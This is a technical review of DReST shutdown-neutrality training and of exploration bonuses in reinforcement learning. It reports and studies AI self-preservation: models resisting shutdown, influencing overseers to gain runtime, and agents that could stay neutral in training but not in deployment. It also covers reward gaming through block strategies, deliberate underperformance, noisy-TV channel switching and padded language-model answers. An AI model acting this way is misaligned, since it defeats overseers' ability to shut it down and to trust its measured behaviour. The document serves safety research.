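The condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), concerns trajectories, which are complete runs of behaviour that end in shutdown. The agent should prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but should have no preference between any two of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

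The agent lacks a preference between short and long runs, which is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose it chooses at random between a short run that collects a coin worth 1 and a long run that collects a coin worth 1, and also between the same short run and a long run that collects a coin worth 2. If it were indifferent in both cases, it would have to be indifferent between the two long runs, yet it always takes the coin worth 2. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, meaning that it does not rank some pairs of options, even as equal. Several theorems suggest that agents will often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown, but they assume complete preferences, so they do not apply to an agent like this.

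Thornley and colleagues also reject designing an agent to prefer an early shutdown. Such an agent would be easy to switch off, but it might give up other things it wants in order to be shut down sooner. It might, for example, behave badly on purpose.

The agent is evaluated on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split, 0.88 for 70/30, about 0.5 for 89/11, and 0 if the agent always makes the same choice. Usefulness is the expected fraction of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

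### From counts to rewards

The agent plays a series of mini-episodes that look identical to it, and the whole series forms a meta-episode. The meta-episode is the window for the count. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin of value c pays

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the same meta-episode with the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of lengths available. The divisor m is the largest total coin value the agent could collect in a mini-episode of the chosen length. Dividing by m gives perfect play a preliminary reward of 1 whatever the length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how steeply the reward falls with repetition. It is unrelated to the λ in the corrected reward earlier. All other actions earn no reward.

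If the agent had chosen all k lengths equally often, it would have chosen each one (i−1)/k times before mini-episode i. So the exponent is the number of times the agent has chosen this length beyond its equal share. When a length is overused, the exponent is positive and the agent receives less than the preliminary reward. When it is underused, the agent receives more.

In an example with four mini-episodes, two possible lengths, λ = 0.9 and perfect play, an agent that always chooses the same length receives 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, a total of about 3.70. An agent that alternates between short and long receives 1, 1.05, 1 and 1.05, a total of about 4.11. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time has an expected total of about 4.01.

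The designers want the coin toss, so they make sure that the agent can't distinguish one mini-episode from another and therefore can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 states that, for any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, a policy that maximises expected return is maximally useful and maximally neutral. It is maximally useful because the factor in λ is always positive, so collecting more of the available coins always increases the reward. For neutrality, the argument is that an agent that sees the same thing every time must use the same probabilities every time. Since choosing a length brings less reward the more often the agent has already chosen it, the agent should do best by making the probabilities equal.

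### One half is stable, but not always optimal

With two lengths, this reasoning can be checked directly. Suppose an agent without memory chooses the long run with probability p in every mini-episode and always plays perfectly. In mini-episode i, the average payments for the two choices are

long: ((1 − 0.1p)/√0.9)^(i−1), and short: ((0.9 + 0.1p)/√0.9)^(i−1).

After the first mini-episode, long and short runs have equal expected reward only if the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. If it favours long runs, short runs have the higher expected reward, and vice versa. A myopic learner therefore moves towards choosing each with probability 1/2, which is the only stable policy however long the meta-episode is.

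To find the optimal policy, we add up the rewards over the whole meta-episode, accounting for how p affects later rewards. The table gives the expected total for several policies.

| Pattern of choices | 4 mini-episodes | 32 mini-episodes | 64 mini-episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length every time | 3.70 | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| Random, 70/30 | 3.96 | 30.6 | 67.6 |
| Random, 50/50 | 4.01 | 32.7 | 66.9 |
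| Strict alternation | 4.11 | 32.9 | 65.7 |
| One length in a block, then the other | 4.11 | 39 | 160 |

With 4 or 32 mini-episodes, an even split is the best an agent without memory can do, so the stable policy is also the optimal one. With 64, the number Thornley and colleagues used in their main experiment, a 70/30 split earns slightly more than an even one. Theorem 5.1 therefore appears to be false as worded, although the formula works as its designers intended in shorter meta-episodes.

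The proof seems to contain an error where it compares policies that switch to equal probabilities partway through a meta-episode. It assumes that making one more choice with equal probabilities can't reduce later rewards. But λ^N is a convex function of the count, so moving a choice from the rarer length to the more common one raises the reward for the rarer length by more than it lowers the reward for the more common one. An uneven record therefore increases the average reward in later mini-episodes. But it also means that the agent more often chooses the length with the lower reward, and over a short meta-episode this loss is larger than the gain.

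The extra reward for a lopsided policy does little practical damage with a myopic learner, which settles at one half anyway. This extra reward is a hidden incentive in the sense used above, and an outer loop that ranked learners by their total DReST reward might reveal it.

### What memory would change

If the agent could see how often it had chosen each length, even a myopic learner would stop choosing at random. The rarer length gives a higher immediate reward, so an ordinary update would teach the agent to pick whichever length it had used less. This policy earns as much reward as strict alternation. It keeps the counts almost perfectly even, but at nearly every step where they differ, the agent definitely prefers either running for longer or stopping sooner.

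A far-sighted learner with memory could earn even more. Over four mini-episodes, the best sequence is two runs of one length followed by two of the other, which earns 4.114, compared with 4.108 for alternation. Over 64, the agent could choose short runs 51 times and then long runs 13 times, for a total of about 160. As it repeats the short run, the reward for another short run shrinks and the reward for a long run grows. By the time it switches, a long run earns about 14.7 times the preliminary reward. This policy doesn't even choose the two lengths equally often, and it is gaming in a clear sense, since the agent builds up a lopsided record in order to earn larger rewards later.

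Thornley and colleagues found that very large rewards make training unstable, and in one set of experiments they capped rewards at 5. A cap helps only partly against an agent with memory, which would still earn about 115 by choosing one length 38 times and the other 26 times. Shorter meta-episodes help more. With 32 mini-episodes, the block strategy (21 runs of one length, then 11 of the other) earns only about 39, compared with 32.7 for choosing by a fair coin.

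*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, addresses the problem of memory by making it part of the method that the agent cannot observe or remember the lengths it chose before. This is easy in the gridworlds. In the original experiments, the agent observes only its position, which coins are left and whether the button is still there.

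Isolating mini-episodes from one another would be harder with an agent that keeps notes or works on a computer whose files persist. The agent could game the reward without remembering its own choices if it had a clue to its position in the series. For example, if a timestamp let it tell odd mini-episodes from even ones, it could make short runs in odd ones and long runs in even ones. Isolation between training runs has failed before, as when the OpenAI agents exchanged messages. None of the experiments in the two papers gives an agent a memory of earlier mini-episodes, so they do not measure how quickly a leaked clue would lead an agent to replace random choices with a schedule.

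### Results in gridworlds

The first experiments used a gridworld, a small grid of cells in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. A run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the shutdown-delay button by entering its cell. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long run. A fully neutral and useful agent therefore presses the button half the time and takes the best coin it can reach on every run.

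Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a default reward equal to the value of the coin. All used tabular REINFORCE, which stores a separate set of action probabilities for each observation. Training covered 2,048 meta-episodes of 64 mini-episodes each, with λ = 0.9. The default agents learned to press the button almost every time and had a mean neutrality of 0.199. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and had a mean neutrality of 0.9945. Usefulness was 0.900 for DReST and 0.936 for the default, so the DReST agents were slightly worse at collecting the coins available to them.

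A neutrality of 0.9945 corresponds to a split of about 54/46, much closer to the stable policy than to the 70/30 split that yields more reward at this length. We would expect this if the updates credit each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode. It also means that the agents became neutral because the learning rule led them to a stable point, not for the reason given in the theorem. At that point they received slightly less reward than they could have.

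Results were similar in eight other gridworlds. In one, the most valuable coin was on the short run and the long run offered only a coin worth 1, but DReST agents still chose randomly between the two lengths. In another, neither kind of agent found the best coin, which was far away, so both had low usefulness, but the DReST agents were still neutral. In a third, the choice of length was spread over many moves, and the agents approached an even split overall without having to choose evenly at each cell.

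Thornley and colleagues tried 40 combinations of λ and meta-episode size. When λ was close to 1 or the meta-episode was short, repeating a choice reduced the reward too little, and neutrality was low. With a small λ and a long meta-episode, the rewards for rarely chosen lengths became so large that training was unstable and usefulness fell. The designer can't simply shorten the meta-episode to remove the block strategy, because that would also weaken the pressure towards neutrality.

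Cullen and colleagues then trained neural network agents and tested them on new gridworlds. They used 976 gridworlds for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for testing, and kept rotated or reflected copies of training gridworlds out of the test set. They trained the agents with PPO and A2C, two policy gradient methods that also train a critic, a network that predicts future reward. DReST could in principle make the critic's predictions oscillate, because the critic's input doesn't include the record that changes the rewards.

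Training worked all the same. These are the test scores after 100 million steps, averaged over five random seeds.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

If neutrality were the same in every gridworld, 0.747 would mean a split of roughly 79/21. The agents clearly carried some randomness over to new gridworlds, but much less than the tabular agents showed in the gridworld they trained on.

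The DReST agents' higher usefulness surprised the researchers. Default agents were more useful on the training gridworlds but less useful on the test ones, which suggests that they had overfitted, or learned details that did not carry over. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that DReST's randomness prevents some of this overfitting, as other ways of adding randomness to training do. The measure might also account for part of the difference. Usefulness is relative to the run length chosen, and default agents always choose the same length in a given gridworld. If they tend to choose lengths at which it is harder to collect everything, that alone would lower their scores.

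### When the two lengths offer very different rewards

Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward before the count is applied. The designer can calculate m exactly in a small gridworld, but in a realistic task the best possible result for each length may be unknown.

Thornley and colleagues tested what happens without the division. They put a coin worth 1 on one run and a coin worth x on the other, varying x from 0.01 to 100. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every x between 0.1 and 10. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, shows that the agents leaned towards the short run at x = 0.1 and towards the long run at x = 10.

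The formula predicts this, because a myopic learner favors the more valuable length until the count has reduced that length's payment to match the other's. With a tenfold difference in value and 64 mini-episodes, the payments balance when the agent chooses the more valuable length about 85% of the time, which gives a neutrality of about 0.6. A smaller λ would bring the split closer to even.

The researchers conclude that a rough estimate of m is enough, though a neutrality of 0.5 allows a strong lean towards one length. They suggest estimating m from the returns that agents achieve. That would add another training statistic to the reward, and an agent could lower the estimate by underperforming, so that ordinary work later counted as excellent. The test with unequal coins shows only how much error in m the method tolerates when the error is fixed in advance, whereas an error that the agent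 controls could keep growing in whichever direction increases its reward.

### Results in language models

The newest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies DReST to two open language models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt describes a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offers four options: a better or worse result at the default shutdown time, and a better or worse result with extra runtime. A model that satisfied POST would choose randomly between the better short option and the better long one, and never pick the other two. Training used 2,048 prompts, with 32 mini-episodes in each meta-episode.

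On 500 new prompts about other kinds of task, both trained models came very close to this. Training raised Qwen's neutrality from 0.009 to 0.998 and Llama's from 0.709 to 0.999. The probability Qwen gave the long options fell from 0.995 to 0.487. Llama's usefulness rose from 0.944 to 1.000, and Qwen's stayed at 1.000.

This shows that the models learned the pattern and could apply it to unfamiliar tasks. But the shutdown in these prompts was hypothetical, and the models chose by picking a letter. The test prompts also had the same format as the training prompts, with the options clearly labelled.

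A harder experiment tested whether the models would accept a lower score to influence when shutdown happens. One prompt concerns a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, when the speech would score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the speech would then score one point less in either case. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximised its expected score would interfere. The researchers want the model to refuse, in line with a condition they call Neutrality, under which an agent never accepts lower scores to shift probability between earlier and later shutdowns.

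| Model | Mean probability of interfering, before → after | Share of prompts where interfering was the likelier choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.620 → 0.297 | 0.594 → 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.418 → 0.227 | 0.530 → 0.000 |

The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so this is evidence that the training transferred to a new kind of decision. A general increase in randomness doesn't explain the change, because it would have moved the probabilities towards 0.5, and they moved past or away from it. But Neutrality requires the agent to refuse every time. The trained Qwen would still interfere in almost three cases out of ten if we sampled its answers according to its probabilities, though it would almost never interfere if it always gave its most likely answer.

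Three controls, with 200 prompts each, help show what the models had learned. In the first, interfering improved the score at each shutdown time and on average, so a sensible agent should interfere. In the second, interfering made no difference to the score at either time. In the third, it lowered the score at each time and on average, so there was no reason to interfere.

Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts. It favoured interfering when this improved the score at each length, was close to indifferent when this left the scores unchanged, and preferred not to interfere when this lowered them. That last preference was weak, which suggests that some of the trained randomness had spread to choices that should have been easy. Llama became reluctant to interfere even when doing so left the scores unchanged or improved them. Its better score on the main test may therefore partly reflect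 a general habit of leaving the shutdown time alone. The theory doesn't describe this habit. A designer worried about shutdown might welcome it, but it could make the model turn down harmless improvements.

An earlier experiment gave a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, prompts in which it could gain time by influencing a human overseer. DReST training reduced how often the model tried to do this from 91% to 47%. The drop is encouraging, but the remaining rate is still high.

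### From random choice in training to behaviour in deployment

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent's learned habit of choosing at random between short and long runs does not directly apply to the choice between allowing and resisting shutdown. In deployment, nothing the agent does settles its shutdown time for certain. Resisting might mean a 1% chance of an early shutdown and a 99% chance of a late one, and allowing shutdown might mean the reverse. Both options leave both lengths possible, so the agent is choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths.

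The argument then needs the principle that an agent with no preference between lengths should not give up anything to change their probabilities. Similarly, if an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference among the flavours on the wheel would not pay the server a dollar to make one of them more likely. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its task, so it should allow the shutdown.

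Thornley and colleagues offer several reasons to expect capable agents to follow this principle. One is that an agent that violates it wastes resources. It spends resources to make one outcome more likely than another, even though it picks at random when it has a free choice between them and could get the same change by picking one more often. Another is that training should discourage such waste, because users don't want an agent to spend their money on changing the odds between outcomes they value equally.

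Their formal proof also relies on assumptions about how preferences over guaranteed outcomes extend to gambles. One is that the agent's preferences are never circular. They consider these assumptions plausible for capable agents but call the overall argument somewhat speculative. The results from Qwen and Llama support the argument's main prediction, that training on guaranteed outcomes makes agents less willing to give something up for influence over uncertain ones.

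The argument offers no protection when resisting has no downside, though according to the paper such cases are probably rare. In the control where interfering had no downside, Qwen was close to indifferent, so a similar agent might resist about half the time in these cases.

The behavioural definition of preference causes another difficulty. An agent may choose at random during training because it doesn't care how long its runs last, or because it has worked out that repetition reduces its reward. Both kinds of agent behave the same way under DReST, so the definition gives them the same preferences. In deployment, repetition no longer reduces reward, so the second kind has no reason to keep choosing randomly and may run for longer whenever this helps it get what it wants. This is another form of the training-gaming problem from the previous section, and a high neutrality score in training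 can't rule it out.

Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a second line of defence, for agents whose other goals have turned out wrong. This defence is useful only if neutrality is easier to instil than good goals. They argue that it is, because a training program can measure the length of a run accurately but may score complicated work wrongly, and because neutrality is a simple condition that should generalise well. The comparison has not yet been made, but Cullen and colleagues plan to test how well POST holds up in unfamiliar situations compared with other conditions that a designer might train for.

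### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents lose performance whenever a longer run would achieve more. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so adding coins to the long run can make the loss arbitrarily large.

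He compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying affects whether you go to jail. Similarly, the agent does as well as possible for each run length but ignores its own influence on that length.

The measure of usefulness does not reflect this loss because it compares the agent's result only with the best possible result for the length the agent chose. In the original gridworld, an ideal default agent and an ideal DReST agent both have a usefulness of 1. The default agent collects a coin worth 3 every time. The DReST agent collects 3 half the time and 2 otherwise, so it averages 2.5, one sixth less.

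Thornley and colleagues report a small "shutdownability tax", by which they mean the extra training needed to reach high usefulness. Their result doesn't answer Thorstad, whose "safety tax" is the performance that the finished agent gives up. He acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their sense of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They chose their measure because collecting the most coins would require a consistent preference for longer runs, which they are trying to prevent.

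Part of the objection applies only to choices whose outcomes are certain. In deployment, a neutral agent is meant to pursue its goals, not choose at random whether to keep working. Cullen and colleagues describe it as treating the chances of each shutdown time as fixed, much as a person might live if they were sure they could not change their risk of dying. Such an agent can still plan and work hard. Thornley argues in earlier theoretical work that it can be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues leave testing this experimentally to future work.

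The objection still holds where the agent could improve its expected results by giving something up for more time. In the mayor's speech example, refusing to interfere counts as a success for DReST, but the agent loses half a point on average by refusing. Better training could not remove this loss, because the agent is supposed to forgo that kind of gain.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for serious danger is weak. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models kept working on maths problems 88–95% of the time after a warning that the next step would shut them down. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour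 in three leading models by telling them more clearly how to comply. Thorstad adds that the task involved no risk of catastrophe, so it is weak evidence of what a model would do when there is one.

These results weaken the claim that current models have a strong drive to stay on. They are less useful for judging the agents that DReST is meant for, which would have bad goals and might understand an instruction but be unwilling to follow it. For those agents, the main uncertainty about DReST is whether they would stay neutral once the count stopped.

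## Bonuses for rarely visited states, and when a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Like DReST, the count bonus gives less reward with each repetition, but it is meant to make an agent explore. The agent receives a bonus of β/√N on its Nth visit to a state, so if it has not yet found any task reward, it still has a reason to try states it has rarely visited, where it may find some.

### Why the bonus fades in a small world

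In a small world, the agent has to revisit states. Suppose there are 100 states and the agent spreads its visits evenly. After 10,000 steps it has visited each state 100 times and receives a bonus of β/10 per step. After a million steps the bonus is β/100. Spreading visits evenly gives the largest possible total, because each further visit to a state adds a smaller bonus than the last.

The agent can't gain by timing its visits either. The fourth visit to a state earns β/2 whenever it happens, so without discounting, the total bonus depends only on how often the agent has visited each state. In DReST, by contrast, the reward for choosing one length grows while the agent chooses the other, which lets the agent gain from the block strategy.

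The bonus can still distort the agent's choices while it lasts. For example, if an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is next to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, waiting one step reduces its return by 0.01. The agent therefore prefers to wander as long as each step brings a bonus larger than that. With β = 0.1, this remains true until it has visited the nearby states about 100 times. The distortion then ends if the count covers the agent's whole history, but it never ends if the count restarts from zero each episode.

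### The noisy TV

Visit counts are little help in a large world. An agent that sees through a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every state looks new. Designers therefore replace the count with an estimate of novelty. Curiosity methods, for example, train a second network to predict what the agent will observe next, and reward the agent more when the prediction error is larger. This error is also a training statistic, because the network learns from the agent's own experience. In a predictable world, the error should shrink as the network improves.

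In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. With one way of encoding the images, curious agents scored higher than randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, longer play creates less familiar patterns of bricks, while losing returns the agent to a start it has seen many times. A curious agent therefore learns to stay alive.

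The bonus's weakness is that random observations keep it from fading to zero. In its general form, the bonus is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to what the agent then observed. If the next observation is random, even the best possible predictions leave an average bonus equal to the entropy of the possible outcomes. A television that shows one of 30 images at random would give a bonus of log 30, or about 3.4, for every image, forever. A count bonus would fade in this case, because each image would have appeared about 100 times after 3,000 viewings, but it would not fade if the screen showed new static each time.

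Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in the games, so they built an environment to produce it. Their agent started in a maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from a goal that paid 1. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity it typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both image encodings they tried, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because the maze was designed to cause it.

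An agent that keeps changing the channel is gaming its reward, since it keeps the prediction error high without helping the network or the search for the goal. Each change brings an immediate reward, so a myopic learner is as vulnerable as a far-sighted one.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first dates from 1991 and rewards prediction errors that shrink over time, which excludes errors about pure noise. The 2021 paper estimates how much of the error is irreducible noise. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) makes the encodings of neighbouring frames as similar as possible. The encodings of random images then converge on their average, which is easy to predict. Another encoding is meant to keep only what the agent's actions affect, so it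 can ignore a television that changes by itself but is vulnerable when the agent holds the remote control. Counting visits to each state reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, where counting is feasible.

Agents rewarded for variety can have the same noisy-TV problem as agents rewarded for prediction errors. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives a three-state example in which such an agent's best policy is to stay beside a source of randomness.

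### Why a difference of potentials changes nothing

Instead of improving the measure of novelty, a designer can arrange the payments so that a poor measure does not change which policy is best. The basic result comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

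F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives the potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The same reasoning applies from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, its value with the bonus is

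Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The bonus changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best.

If an agent gets a bonus of 1 for each step towards a goal and nothing for a step away, it can step back and forth forever and collect 1 every two steps. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) cites a 1998 study of an agent learning to ride a bicycle as a real case of a bonus that rewarded going in cycles. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, and there is no discounting, a step forward adds 1 and a step back subtracts 1, so the loop earns nothing.

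Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except positive linear rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. More changes may be harmless for a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set.

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still help, because it affects what the agent tries first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential affects learners such as Q-learning in the same way as adding that potential to their initial Q-values. The bonus works like a first guess about which states are good, and experience later corrects it.

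The result needs one adjustment when episodes end, because the term γᴺΦ(s_N) then no longer vanishes and the agent can influence which state it finishes in. Suppose exit A gives a task reward of 1 and has potential 0, while exit B gives a task reward of 0.5 and has potential 1. Without discounting, the agent receives 0.5 more by leaving through B, although A is better for the task. The standard solution is to treat the potential as zero at the last step of every episode (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*).

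### Potentials that change during training

A potential based on the agent's own record changes as the agent learns, but the original proof assumed a fixed one. Devlin and Kudenko extended it to potentials that vary with time:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. The exact condition is that the bonus must use each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there. The amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state then matches the amount added when it entered, so the sum telescopes as before, however the potentials change.

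Suppose an agent receives 10 for entering a state with potential 10, and its visit lowers the potential to 4. If the program subtracts 4 when the agent leaves, the agent keeps 6 and can gain more wherever its visits lower a potential. If the program subtracts the original 10 instead, the agent keeps nothing from the visit.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Q-learning agents learned the 41-step route in both versions even though the potentials never converged, but they took longer than agents without a bonus.

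In their second experiment, two agents played a game in which they could take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, which paid 10 if their choices matched and −10 if they did not. With several agents, the theorem guarantees that the bonus leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Without a bonus, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. With random potentials, they learned to coordinate more often, because the bonus changed how they explored and therefore which equilibrium they reached.

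### Making a count bonus pay itself back

A plain count bonus does not have the potential form. It is always positive, so the agent collects a positive total bonus on every loop. A loop through ten states that the agent has visited 100 times each still gives it about β, and no later step subtracts that amount. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that exploration bonuses may change the optimal policy for this reason, but adds that in many experiments they have helped agents learn better policies. A designer who only wants an agent to find a hard-to-reach goal may accept a slightly distorted optimum.

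Forbes and colleagues found a simple way to avoid paying it. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual until the last step of the episode. On that step, instead of a bonus, it receives a charge that cancels all the earlier ones. If the steps run from 0 to N − 1, the last payment is

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

Because of the powers of γ, a bonus adds more to the final charge the earlier it is received. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 100 steps before the end adds about 2.7. The bonuses and the charge add up to exactly zero when they are all discounted back to the start.

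At any point in the episode, future bonuses will cancel out completely, leaving only the deduction for earlier bonuses. The agent's current action can't change that deduction, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on the agent's later actions. This is true of counts and prediction errors, but not of empowerment, whose value depends partly on what the agent does next.

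The conversion also removes any reward for manipulating the record. The bonuses in each episode add up to zero whatever the counts are, so the second part of the derivative in the opening section is zero. Even a learner that planned over many episodes would gain nothing by saving unvisited states for later.

The bonus can still encourage exploration, but only in a learner that reacts to immediate bonuses before it has learned to expect the charge that cancels them, such as a Q-learner or an agent with a critic. If plain REINFORCE credits every action with the whole episode's return, the bonuses and the charge cancel before the update, and the bonus has no effect. Forbes and colleagues want the agent to follow the bonuses early in training and take a long time to discover that they are worthless.

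They tested the method in a gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits within a single episode and α sets the weight. One version of the conversion first subtracts the running average of past bonuses from each new bonus. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training.

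| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain count bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Converted bonus | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Converted bonus, average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

Values near 635 mean that the agent almost never reached the goal. In the two harder settings, agents with the plain bonus learned the task but took longer routes than agents with the averaged version. In the last column, agents with the averaged version also learned sooner, after 1.26 million steps instead of 6.07 million.

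Both conversions have the same guarantee, but without averaging the agent failed in two of the three settings. Forbes and colleagues suggest that this version gives positive bonuses throughout the episode and then a large penalty, so the agent wrongly learns that places it reaches late are bad. In this task the goal is one of those places. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy is still the one that reaches the goal. It doesn't guarantee that a learner will find that policy quickly, or before training stops.

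A second test used random network distillation, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. On a short path beside a cliff, this bonus distracted the agent so much that it did not reach the goal. With the averaged conversion, the agent did as well as one without a bonus. In a longer version of the task, no agent reached a stable policy in the time available. These are small environments. The first test also measured variation across 16 parallel copies of the environment, which is weak evidence of how much separate training runs would differ.

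A longer follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), adds a broader family of conversions called Generalized Reward Matching and proves that it includes every potential-based bonus.

### Diversity bonuses for language models

Yang and colleagues list intrinsic motivation, which includes count and curiosity bonuses, among the ways to make language models explore. Counting whole answers would be useless because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. A diversity bonus instead compares answers that the model writes at the same time.

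*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to mathematics in a method called DIVER. The model writes eight answers to each question, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DIVER measures textual diversity, which is low when an answer shares many word sequences with the other seven, and equational diversity, which is the fraction of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others.

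The training program caps the diversity score at 0.65 and multiplies it by a weight that starts at 0.1. It adds the result to the reward only if the answer is correct, so a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 1 and 1.065. The weight falls during training, so the model explores more at the start than at the end.

Hu and colleagues tested giving the bonus to all answers and giving it only to wrong ones. In both cases, accuracy on test questions fell severely and the answers became extremely long, because long answers scored higher on diversity. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. This is a clear case of a language model gaming a bonus, and it did not require access to the bonus formula.

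On a hard question, giving the bonus to every answer can reward rambling more than a serious attempt. Suppose a serious attempt has a 1% chance of being correct and a diversity score of 0.5, while a long, rambling answer is never correct but has the maximum diversity score of 0.65. If every answer can earn the bonus, the serious attempt earns 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 on average and the rambling one earns 0.065. If only correct answers can earn it, the serious attempt earns about 0.0105 on average and the rambling one earns nothing.

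The cap has weaker support, because Hu and colleagues did not test it separately from the other safeguards. They did vary the weight of the bonus and found only a small loss of accuracy at high weights. One possible reason is that the training method rescales rewards within each group of answers. When all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so the bonus determines the whole update however small its weight.

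Hu and colleagues also claim that DIVER leaves the optimal policy unchanged because its bonus is a difference of potentials, where the potential is the diversity of the text so far, but this appears to be wrong. The bonuses telescope to a total of γᵀ times the diversity of the finished answer, where T is the answer's length. The standard solution sets this final term to zero, which here would leave no bonus. With the term included, a model that always gives the same correct answer is optimal for the original reward but not for the new one.

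Forbes and colleagues describe a similar mistake in an earlier method for converting arbitrary bonuses into potentials. Other researchers later proved that the method does not preserve the optimal policy in general.

The rule about correct answers and the small size of the bonus protect DIVER. A model that is always correct but never varied earns 1 per answer. A model that gets the maximum bonus must be correct at least 94% of the time to earn as much, so in the reward before rescaling, diversity is never worth more than about six percentage points of accuracy.

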